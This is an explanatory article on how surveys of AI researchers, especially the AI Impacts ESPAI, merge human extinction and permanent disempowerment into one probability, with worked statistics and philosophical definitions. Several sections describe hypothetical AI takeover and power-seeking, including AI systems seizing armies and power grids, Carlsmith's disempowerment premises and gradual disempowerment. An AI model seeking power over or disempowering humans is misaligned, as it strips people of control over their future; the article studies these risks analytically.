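# Combining human extinction with permanent disempowerment in AI risk estimates and surveys

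## Extinction, disempowerment and the question that joins them

Since at least the early 1970s, researchers have asked people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) how badly the technology might turn out for humanity. The best-known modern version of the question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate the probability of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...", giving a single percentage for both outcomes together.

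*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,321 researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. One researcher who answers 5% may think that if AI goes badly wrong, everybody dies. Another may think people will almost certainly survive, and put the 5% on their losing control of the world for good. Because both give the same number, readers can't tell how much of it is extinction. Headline writers left out disempowerment anyway. In January 2024 the headlines were all variations on a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

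### What the terms cover

Extinction means that no living humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their collective future, and it is permanent if they can never regain that control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects short descriptions of both. For extinction, it quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a machine that "doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans now use.

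*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors, describes several societal systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". Disempowerment could happen without any attack if companies, courts and ministries all handed their decisions to AI systems because the systems did the work better and more cheaply. Billions of people might still be alive afterwards, some of them comfortable, but with no means of changing how the world is run.

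The words "permanent and severe" matter because a loss of influence can also be temporary or mild. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list eleven scenarios that researchers rated for how much concern they deserved. In one of them, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and leave people with less say in decisions. That loss might end after a decade. It counts as disempowerment in the combined question only if it is about as lasting and as grave as extinction, and people disagree about which cases meet that standard.

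An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power without humans' agreement, whether or not humans survive. For example, AI systems that run armies, power grids and data centres might stop taking instructions and prove impossible to remove. The idea dates back to at least 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. The question, as Michie reported it, did not specify whether anyone would survive the takeover.

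An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of the value that humanity's future could have had. The term is broader than extinction and disempowerment. For example, a war fought with AI-designed weapons could leave a few million survivors whose descendants never rebuild anything like a modern civilisation. Humans would not be extinct or ruled by machines, but most of their future's potential value would be lost.

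The table sets some of these possibilities side by side.

| What happens | Extinction or disempowerment? | AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and use up the resources people live on | Extinction | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and keep humans alive but powerless for good | Disempowerment | Yes |
| Institutions hand control to AI step by step until nobody can take it back | Disempowerment | No, since nobody seized anything |
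| A terrorist group releases an AI-designed pathogen that kills everyone | Extinction | No |
| Survivors of an AI-assisted war never rebuild | Unclear | No |

An estimate of AI takeover therefore cannot replace an answer to the combined question. The pathogen and the step-by-step handover count towards the combined answer but not towards takeover. A takeover that humans later reversed would count as a takeover but not as permanent disempowerment.

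P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. The outcome has no agreed definition, and its meaning can change within a single page. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* introduces p(doom) as a name for experts' estimates of human extinction, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition, which covers all "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It also presents 14.4%, the mean answer to a combined question with a 100-year limit, as researchers' estimate of "extinction risk".

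### What a combined 5% allows

Nobody can be extinct and alive at the same time, so extinction and disempowerment with survival exclude each other. When two outcomes exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment with survival)

The words "with survival" prevent double counting in the sum. Humans could lose control and die out a century later, and a respondent might otherwise count that case under both headings. The simplest way to avoid this is to sort cases by how they end, so that disempowerment followed by extinction counts only as extinction.

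Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the left side is 5%, extinction can be anything from 0% to 5%, and disempowerment with survival makes up the rest. A researcher who puts extinction at 4.9% and disempowerment with survival at 0.1% gives the same answer as one who reverses those figures, although their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 49. An answer of 0% means both parts are 0%, but the range widens as the answer rises, and at 50% extinction can be anything from 0% to 50%.

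To get from the combined figure to extinction, one needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event on the assumption that another event happens. Here it is the chance that humans go extinct, given that one of the two outcomes occurs:

P(extinction) = P(extinction, given either outcome) × P(either outcome)

A respondent who puts the combined risk at 5% implies a 1% chance of extinction if they think one in five of these disasters would kill everyone, and a 4.5% chance if they think nine in ten would. Answers to the combined question do not include this fraction, so averaging them cannot recover it.

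Survey results also depend on how the group's answers are summarised. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. The mean is their total divided by their number, so a few very high answers can pull it up. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing most human professions as well as a typical person. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and some chose very late ones. High answers also pulled up the mean on the combined question, where the 2023 median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) corrected the misreading that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

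The mean estimates for extinction and disempowerment add up to the mean for the two combined, but the medians may not. Suppose Ann puts 10% on extinction and 0% on disempowerment, Ben puts 0% on extinction and 10% on disempowerment, and Carla puts 0% on both. Their combined estimates are 10%, 10% and 0%, so the combined median is 10%, even though the medians for extinction alone and disempowerment alone are both 0%. The means are 3.3% for each outcome and 6.7% for the two together. If everyone answers consistently, the median for extinction still cannot exceed the combined median, because no one's estimate for extinction exceeds their own combined estimate.

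That "if" may not hold, because different people usually answer different versions of a survey question. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. Yet the median answer to the second question was 10%, against 5% for the first. AI Impacts suggested that the difference may be noise, since separate random groups can differ by chance, or may reflect the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a description more likely when it fits a familiar story.

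### Where the wording came from

The combined question grew out of an older one that did not mention disempowerment. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups, including the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, to fill in a short questionnaire, and 170 replied. One item asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", received an average of 18% from all respondents and 8% from the most-cited authors.

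For the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same five outcomes. They set a stricter requirement for the machine, which now had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also changed the wording in parentheses, so the worst outcome became "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" (AI Impacts, *2016 ESPAI questions printout*). The median respondent gave this outcome a 5% probability.

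The edit probably made the question easier to understand, since few machine learning researchers would have had a definition of "existential catastrophe" ready. But Müller and Bostrom's parenthesis had named a whole category, and "e.g." introduces only one example, so respondents had to guess what else counted. They could reasonably have included a nuclear war or a century of mass poverty under "extremely bad".

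Kelsey Piper (2024) wrote in *expert survey on ai risk*, a newsletter for the news site Vox, that the team asked for more detail in 2022 in response to criticism of the 2016 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the change more as her own reconsideration. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote that the levels of badness in the old item "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added two questions "about human extinction explicitly". Both the general question and the one about failure to control AI included the phrase about similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace later attributed the wider wording, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, to an interest in scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity.

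The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" fixed the problem with the 2016 item, which left unclear how bad an outcome respondents had in mind. It excludes, for example, a nuclear war from which the world recovers. But the 2022 questions introduced a new ambiguity, because one could not tell which of two outcomes respondents had in mind.

The old five-outcome item also differs from the new combined questions because it is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a machine ever exists, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if it does, should answer 10% to the old item. The same beliefs contribute only 5% to their answer to a combined question, before they add any risk from less capable systems. The two kinds of question have produced similar medians, but this difference makes the match weaker evidence of what "extremely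 bad" meant to respondents than it first appears.

Grace's own post mixes the terms. It labels the combined answers "P(doom)" and, in one sentence, compares the median for "x-risk" (existential risk) from failure to control AI with the median for "human extinction from AI in general". The footnotes show that both phrases referred to the same pair of outcomes. A reader objected in the comments. Until checking the footnotes, the reader had seen nothing odd in a 10% figure for x-risk and a 5% figure for extinction, because existential risk is the broader category.

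AI Impacts kept both questions in 2023 and added a third, which limits the outcome to the next 100 years. Each respondent saw one of the three. Other researchers have since borrowed the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts it for an audience at Harvard, who chose from ranges of percentages instead of typing a number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the 2023 question with 241 language models from 33 developers, and each model returned one probability for both outcomes.

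## What counts as permanent and severe disempowerment

Anyone who answers the combined question has to decide which futures count as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Almost everyone would include a world where machines keep the last few thousand humans in cages. The harder case is a world where a kind and competent AI system runs everything and nobody can vote it out. Two researchers could expect the same future and still give different percentages because only one of them counts that world as disempowerment.

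### The words of the question

Power can belong to a person, a government or the whole species. If disempowerment meant that a typical person cannot change how the world is run, it would already have happened. A government can lose its power to a rival government or a company while humans remain in charge of the world. The survey's phrase, "the human species", suggests a more general loss, after which no person or group can steer events. The phrase applies less clearly if one dictator ends up with all the power, because the dictator is human. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales does call this disempowerment, since a group that uses AI to seize power disempowers all other humans.

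Extinction is permanent because nobody remains to undo it. Disempowered survivors might still regain control someday, so calling their disempowerment permanent is a prediction about all later time. Suppose an AI system could return control to humans at any moment but never will. Carlsmith (2021) raises a version of this puzzle in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Very good futures remain "open" to a totalitarian regime or an AI system in the sense that it could choose them, just as Carlsmith could choose to jump out of a window. Such an AI system has permanently disempowered humans if "permanent" means that recovery will never happen, but not if it means that recovery is impossible.

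"Severe" could describe how much power people lose or how bad their lives are without it. People with little power can still live well. Young children, for example, have almost no say in how their household is run, but many of them are happy.

The word "similarly" compares disempowerment with extinction without saying in what respect. It may apply only to "permanent", so that the loss has to last as long as extinction does and "severe" just means large. A respondent may instead take the comparison to be about badness, and count only outcomes about as bad as everyone dying. The most natural reading, and the strictest, is that disempowerment must be comparable to extinction in both duration and badness. On that reading, someone who thinks almost nothing is as bad as extinction will count hardly any disempowerment, and their answer to the combined question will be close to their estimate for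 extinction alone.

### Survival in the same class as extinction

Philosophers grouped extinction with some kinds of survival long before the survey did. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk "terminal" if it would either wipe out its victims or permanently leave them far less able to live as they hoped. Death and life in prison are both terminal for a person, as are genocide and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind as a whole. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

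Bostrom then sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into something more advanced. In a "shriek", some beings do become more advanced, but they achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both a bang, if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and a shriek, if it takes over and builds a world around its faulty goals. He nevertheless gave one estimate for existential disasters of every kind and cause, writing that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25%.

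*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the classes. Besides extinction, they included "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches its full technological capability, and "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches it but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value is ever realized. The last class, "subsequent ruination", covers a good start that later goes permanently wrong. Bostrom described the three survival classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, which is close to the judgment respondents have to make about the word "similarly" in the survey.

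The case for comparing extinction with permanent disempowerment depends on how many people could live in the future. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. The roughly eight billion people alive now are less than a millionth of that. With space travel and minds that run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. If every possible life counts equally, nearly all of the loss from extinction comes from lives that never happen, and a civilisation that survives but stays small forever loses nearly all of those lives too. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive will not find the two outcomes comparable, because extinction would kill everyone they know, while stagnation might still allow ordinary lives.

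Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses simpler categories. An existential catastrophe can leave a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form "with little or no value". Neither philosopher has a category called disempowerment. They sort futures by how much value remains, whereas the survey's wording is about power. A miserable population under AI rule is both disempowered and living in a dystopia. If the population were contented, it would be just as disempowered, but it would be hard to say that its world had little or no value.

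Bostrom and Ord also use "humanity" more broadly than the survey uses "human species". Bostrom uses it to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Biological humans could therefore disappear without humanity going extinct in either sense, provided suitable successors lived on.

### Six hard cases

The table applies two meanings of "similarly" to futures that respondents might have in mind. Someone who requires both would count a future only if it passes in both columns.

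| Future | Counts if the loss must be large and as lasting as extinction? | Counts if it must be as bad as extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take the galaxies and leave humans a thriving solar system | Unclear, since humans still run their own affairs | Only if the galaxies were humanity's to lose |
| A humane AI guardian rules and nobody can dismiss it | Yes | No, unless self-rule matters about as much as survival |
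| AI systems hold a small human population captive | Yes | Yes, on most views |
| Humans slowly lose influence through the economy | Yes, if they cannot reverse it | Mainly if they can no longer meet basic needs |
| A human dictator uses AI to rule for good | Yes, if "species" means nearly everyone | Depends on how the dictator and any successors rule |
| Humans choose to hand over to AI successors who share their values | Yes, taken literally | No, if the successors' lives count |

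Whether the thriving solar system is a huge loss depends on whose lives count. If only human lives count, it seems to be an existential catastrophe. Humans who kept only Earth would get about one part in 10³⁶ of the lives in Bostrom's larger estimate, and a solar system would hold more but still a minute fraction. Bostrom's "humanity", however, includes AI systems because they are intelligent life from Earth, so the potential would not be lost if they filled the galaxies with good lives. The survey's wording is narrower and concerns only the human species, which would have lost its say over nearly everything beyond its home, however happy the AI systems were.

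Under the humane guardian, people lose all control over their collective future but may live better than anyone does today. Bostrom suggested in the 2013 paper that permanently preventing humans from changing their own biological nature might be an existential catastrophe. A guardian that kept everyone comfortable but never let them move beyond their present biology could therefore count as one, though many people living under it would see nothing wrong.

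Captivity is the easiest case to classify. Bostrom expected general agreement that it would be an existential catastrophe if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused, and nobody reversed the situation. But if the captives live in comfort, their lives are similar to life under the guardian. The main difference is the number of people, and perhaps what happened to the rest.

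*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the economy shrinks while they stay well off. Wages fall towards nothing as a share of national income, but people live on investments, government payments or a basic income, and the economy grows quickly. More and more of that growth goes to computing infrastructure and projects that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative version as "an enormous loss of human potential", because humans could no longer direct resources towards ends they choose. A survey respondent who compares relative disempowerment with everyone dying might not count it as severe.

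A permanent human dictatorship could be either a crunch or a shriek in Bostrom's 2002 scheme. A stable world government that permanently blocks further progress is a crunch. If a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, the future may reflect only that group's values, and whether that is a shriek depends on what those values are. Bostrom also described a takeover by an upload, meaning a person's mind transferred to a computer with its memories, values and consciousness intact. This would be a human dictatorship if the upload counts as human, but otherwise it could be called an AI takeover.

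The voluntary handover shows how much "disempowerment" depends on consent. Carlsmith writes that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path for humanity if it is one "we *chose*, on purpose", and limits the argument to disempowerment that nobody intended. The survey's phrase has no such limit. If the humans who handed over power later decided not to have children, the species would also go extinct in the ordinary sense. A respondent who read the question literally would have to count this as the worst outcome in it, even if they hoped for it.

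### Disempowerment as one step in an argument

Carlsmith's report makes the judgement about value explicit. It sets out six premises about what happens by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are powerful, make plans and understand how power would help them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
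4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the first five numbers gives about 5.4% for permanent disempowerment. The sixth lowers this to about 5.1% for existential catastrophe. (Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% in 2022.) Someone who accepts the first five numbers but thinks life under AI rule has an even chance of going well should put the sixth at 50%, which gives 2.7%. They would agree with Carlsmith about what AI systems are likely to do, but not about how much would be lost.

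One bad reason to doubt the sixth premise, according to Carlsmith, is that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover the right values and act on them. A program designed to lose at chess does not, as it gets smarter, start to see that it ought to win or reduce poverty instead. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or would share enough human values to produce a decent future. Carlsmith admits to having thought less about this premise, so the 95% is a quick judgement. Survey respondents have to judge the same question when the wording combines extinction with disempowerment.

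*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) keeps disempowerment and catastrophe as separate premises, but states each unconditionally. It also argues that an AI system that finds power useful would completely disempower humanity only if it cared so little about the consequences that doing so seemed acceptable. An AI system with some concern for people might therefore seek a great deal of power without taking all of it.

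Carlsmith's sixth premise distinguishes losing power from losing value, but none of the premises distinguishes extinction from survival. Carlsmith counts extinction as one way humans could be disempowered, so the 5.4% estimate includes both worlds where everyone is dead and worlds where people live on without control.

The philosopher Leonard Dung uses the word in the same inclusive way. In 2024 he argued that humanity will permanently lose its power to AI by 2100, and he gave human extinction as an example of this. Extinction counts because dead people have no power. Dung has explained that he mainly means perpetual oppression or extinction, which would leave out the humane guardian.

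In this usage, disempowerment includes extinction, so "extinction or disempowerment" means the same as "disempowerment" alone. Suppose a researcher puts the probability of extinction at 3% and of survival without control at 2%. Their probability of disempowerment in Dung's sense is 5%, and so is their answer to the combined question. A reader who thought the 5% excluded extinction might add the 3% again and report 8%.

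### Near-extinction or a good life

In *Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that people tend to hear "disempowerment" as either implying extinction or describing a good place to live, the latter partly because many people today already feel both disempowered and fine. Nesov contrasts it with "eutopia", a future in which humans who wish to can grow into much more capable beings, under their own direction and with no limit on how much they eventually matter. In a disempowered future, AI systems might allow a few people to grow but keep them in what he calls "purely ornamental roles".

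Because of this, some arguments fail to address the other side's view. When someone warns that AI will kill everyone, others may reply that AI systems would probably keep some humans alive. Nesov thinks many of the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts extinction from advanced AI, would still point to disempowerment if AI systems cared about humans just enough to preserve them. For anyone who thinks disempowerment is also terrible, an objection that addresses only extinction therefore leaves most of the worry unanswered. Someone arguing for eutopia has the opposite problem, because listeners may expect disempowerment to be about as pleasant and much more likely.

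Disempowerment would add little to survey answers under either of Nesov's readings. Respondents who assume that disempowerment leads to extinction have already counted it as extinction, and those who picture a good life under disempowerment will leave it out because it is nowhere near "similarly severe". Disempowerment adds a lot only for respondents who expect humans to survive in a state almost as bad as extinction, or who consider whether disempowerment is permanent but not how bad it is.

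In a separate exchange, Nesov distinguished two senses of "disempowerment". In one, humans can never reach the stars but their civilisation develops in its own direction. In the other, AI systems shape human civilisation to their own preferences and manipulate people in the process. The other participant asked whether the average person, who has little influence either way, would notice much difference. Perhaps they wouldn't, but the distinction matters for the survey question, because "disempowerment of the human species" describes manipulated humans much better than it describes a free civilisation with neighbours it cannot displace.

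In another post, Nesov made the stronger claim that a 20% p(doom) is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, because many people do not count the thriving solar system scenario as doom, even though AI systems get nearly all of the four billion galaxies humanity could otherwise reach. A low p(doom) can therefore sound like optimism about humanity's long-term future when the speaker has only ruled out the most frightening outcomes.

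Several readers objected to putting the loss of galaxies in the same category as everyone's violent death. One argued that people judge the future compared with what they have now, and nobody now owns the galaxies or counts on having them. When people include permanent disempowerment in "doom", this reader thought, they picture something like *The Matrix*, or at best the overzealous caretakers of *WALL-E*. Nesov replied that humanity is the only intelligent species known to be in a position to claim those resources, so losing them to AI systems would be a real loss. Another reader pointed out that humans might never expand into space anyway, because of the expense or orbital debris, and that it would be odd to call a flourishing civilisation doomed for that reason. Nesov conceded that he had overstated how often people use "doom" for slight disempowerment.

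The objectors are right about ordinary language, and probably about how most survey respondents would read "similarly severe". Losing the galaxies may still matter, so it needs its own name and its own estimate. One reader had the same difficulty with the term "existential catastrophe", reasoning that a future that loses 99% of humanity's potential could still be unbelievably good, and so reserved the term for losses above about 99.999%.

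### Whether survivors would stay alive

The case for combining the outcomes would be stronger if disempowerment usually led to extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. Kulveit and colleagues write more cautiously that it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes".

The argument starts from how much the economy depends on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Businesses need workers and customers, so they mostly produce things people want. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, wages collapse and people have less to spend. AI-run businesses can then outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing become more expensive even as total output grows, and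 supply chains that exist only to keep humans alive may become unprofitable. Some things people don't need to survive, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could stay cheap.

A government could tax AI businesses and give people the money, but governments look after citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. Oil-rich states that do not need their citizens' taxes are often less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by AI profits. Automated police and armies would also remove mutiny and revolution as last resorts. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, describes a similar limit on cultures, which until now have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive.

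Carlsmith gives a related argument for the case where AI systems have seized some power by force or trickery and humans agree to share the rest. The arrangement may not last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to take more power, and their continued presence would give them chances to do it.

The longer disempowerment lasts, the more likely the survivors are to go extinct. If humans faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, they would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than one in ten thousand of lasting ten thousand. Bostrom made the broader argument that, over longer periods, civilisations stuck at a middling level of technology become more likely to either advance beyond it or collapse. Permanently disempowered humans cannot regain power, so extinction is the main way their situation could end. But the yearly risk could change,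 and humans in full control would face risks too. An AI system able to hold power for ten thousand years might also be very good at preventing plagues and asteroid strikes.

The economic argument also has a gap. Kulveit and colleagues say that human *flourishing* takes substantial resources in global terms, but extinction requires that people cannot even survive. Keeping a few million humans alive would take far fewer resources than giving billions a good life, and a civilisation spread across many stars would have to give up an even smaller share of what it has. For roughly this reason, Nesov gives humanity a moderate chance of being left alive, though with only a trivial share of the reachable universe. He finds this plausible if AI systems keep some human-like concern for people. Sceptics answer that humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, simply by using the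 land. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they cannot understand. But cattle are numerous only because they are useful to their owners, while humans whose work nobody needs would have to depend on goodwill or on needing few resources.

A critic of Dung's argument offered another reason to expect survival. Standard economic models of war predict that rivals with different goals will usually bargain, because fighting harms both sides. But a deal would be hard to enforce if AI systems keep getting stronger, because humans would have little means of making the systems honour it later, and the systems could do little to prove that they would.

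Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that gradual scenarios would lead to permanent disempowerment. He objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas in real societies people notice what is happening, organise and fight back, which changes the direction of technologies. For example, disempowerment might stop if mass unemployment led voters to elect a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this, arguing that relying on the state to fix the economy gives the state more power over people who no longer have leverage over it. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to lower the probability of gradual disempowerment. It is less relevant to what follows if disempowerment becomes permanent, because by then any resistance has failed.

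These arguments justify moving some probability from disempowerment to extinction, but not treating the two as the same outcome. The amount to move also depends on the question's time limit. Suppose a respondent expects AI systems to take control in 2070 and the last humans to die in 2400. That future counts as extinction if the question has no end date, but as disempowerment with survival if the question covers only the next 100 years.

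## The combined question in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked the combined question with and without a 100-year limit in October 2023, in what was then the largest survey of AI researchers.

### Who answered, and which question they saw

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the email addresses it found worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. For the 2022 survey, the team had contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML alone, and 738 of them (17%) took part.

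Each respondent in 2023 saw one of the three versions of the combined question, chosen at random. About half got the general version, roughly a quarter got the version about humans' inability to control AI, and the rest got the version with the 100-year limit. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

Under this design, 95% of the 2,778 respondents answered a version of the question, as AI Impacts explains in its FAQ. Some readers saw 655 answers to the 100-year version and wrongly concluded that most respondents had skipped the question.

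| Version of the combined question | 2022: answers | Mean | Median | 2023: answers | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Both medians stayed the same between the two surveys, and neither mean moved by much more than a percentage point, even though ChatGPT came out in between and the second survey covered four more venues.

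The control version again had the higher median, although it covers a narrower risk. Luck could explain the 2022 result, but in 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points. That is about 2.7 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between random groups like these, and luck alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The wording probably affected the answers, perhaps because losing control of AI is a familiar story.

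Adding the 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points. If this difference is accurate, almost 90% of the average risk falls within the next century. This is plausible, because the same researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. But a 1.8-point difference between these groups could easily be due to chance, so respondents may also have paid little attention to the limit.

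The averages don't show how much respondents disagreed. On the general version, at least half answered 5% or less, while at least a quarter answered 19% or more. The journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues describes the table's last column as the share of people who gave "greater than" 10%, but the label on the matching chart reads "10% or higher". The label must be right, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10% to the control version, its median would be above 10%.

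### Comparison with "extremely bad" outcomes

All respondents also got the older five-outcome question about high-level machine intelligence. The 2,704 people who answered gave the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

The combined questions let AI Impacts check whether answers about extremely bad outcomes included many disasters milder than extinction. Grace and colleagues observed that both kinds of question got similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. They wrote that this "might suggest" that most of the probability on extremely bad outcomes came from extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

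They may be right, but the medians are weak evidence for it, and the means do not match. The general combined question has a mean of 16.2%, nearly twice the 9% for extremely bad outcomes. If anything, it should be lower, because almost anyone would count extinction and comparable disempowerment as extremely bad, and a category should get at least as much probability as the outcomes it contains. The older question, about extremely bad outcomes, also tells people to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should raise its figure further unless they expect a lot of risk from less capable systems.

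The question format may partly explain the results. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may assign less to the worst one than people who only have to give a single number. If so, answers to the two questions are not directly comparable, and similar results do not show that people had the same disasters in mind.

The answers to the two questions also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the general combined question rose by half a percentage point. If extinction and disempowerment made up most of the "extremely bad" answers, the two means should have fallen together. The combined question had only 149 answers in 2022, so chance could have hidden a fall of about three points, but is unlikely to have hidden a fall of five. AI Impacts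 also changed the order of some questions between the surveys, which might have affected one question more than the other.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both years, even though the mean fell by more than a third. People probably prefer round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and when many give the same number, the median can stay the same while other answers change. Two medians could therefore both be 5% even if respondents had quite different outcomes in mind. But Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences in which the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

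A better test would compare each person's two answers. Someone who puts 20% on extremely bad outcomes and 5% on extinction or disempowerment must have other disasters in mind. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone could count how many people answered this way.

Even if the answers to the two questions matched perfectly, readers could not tell how much of the stated probability is for extinction, because anyone who considers permanent disempowerment extremely bad will count both outcomes in both questions.

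Subtracting the older question's result from the combined result does not give a credible estimate of disempowerment. Extinction is the older question's only example, but it is introduced with "e.g.", so respondents could count other outcomes too. The subtraction would put disempowerment at 0% using the medians and 7.2% using the means.

### What the results imply about extinction

The combined results do set upper limits on what the same people could consistently have said about extinction. For the general version:

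- The median for extinction is at most 5%.
- The mean for extinction is at most 16.2%.
- At most 47% of respondents put extinction at 10% or more.

AI Impacts argues that its questions together support a median of at least 5% for "extinction or similar", since including more causes or more years can only raise the risk. That reasoning holds for extinction and permanent disempowerment combined. Counting extinction alone can only lower the figure, so the general version of the question supports a median of at most 5% for extinction, with no lower limit except zero.

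Finding the median for disempowerment would not solve the problem, because medians do not subtract any more reliably than they add. Suppose five people give these estimates:

| Person | Extinction | Disempowerment with survival | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Elsa | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Femi | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Gus | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Hana | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| **Median** | **2%** | **4%** | **5%** |
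| **Mean** | **11.6%** | **6.8%** | **18.4%** |

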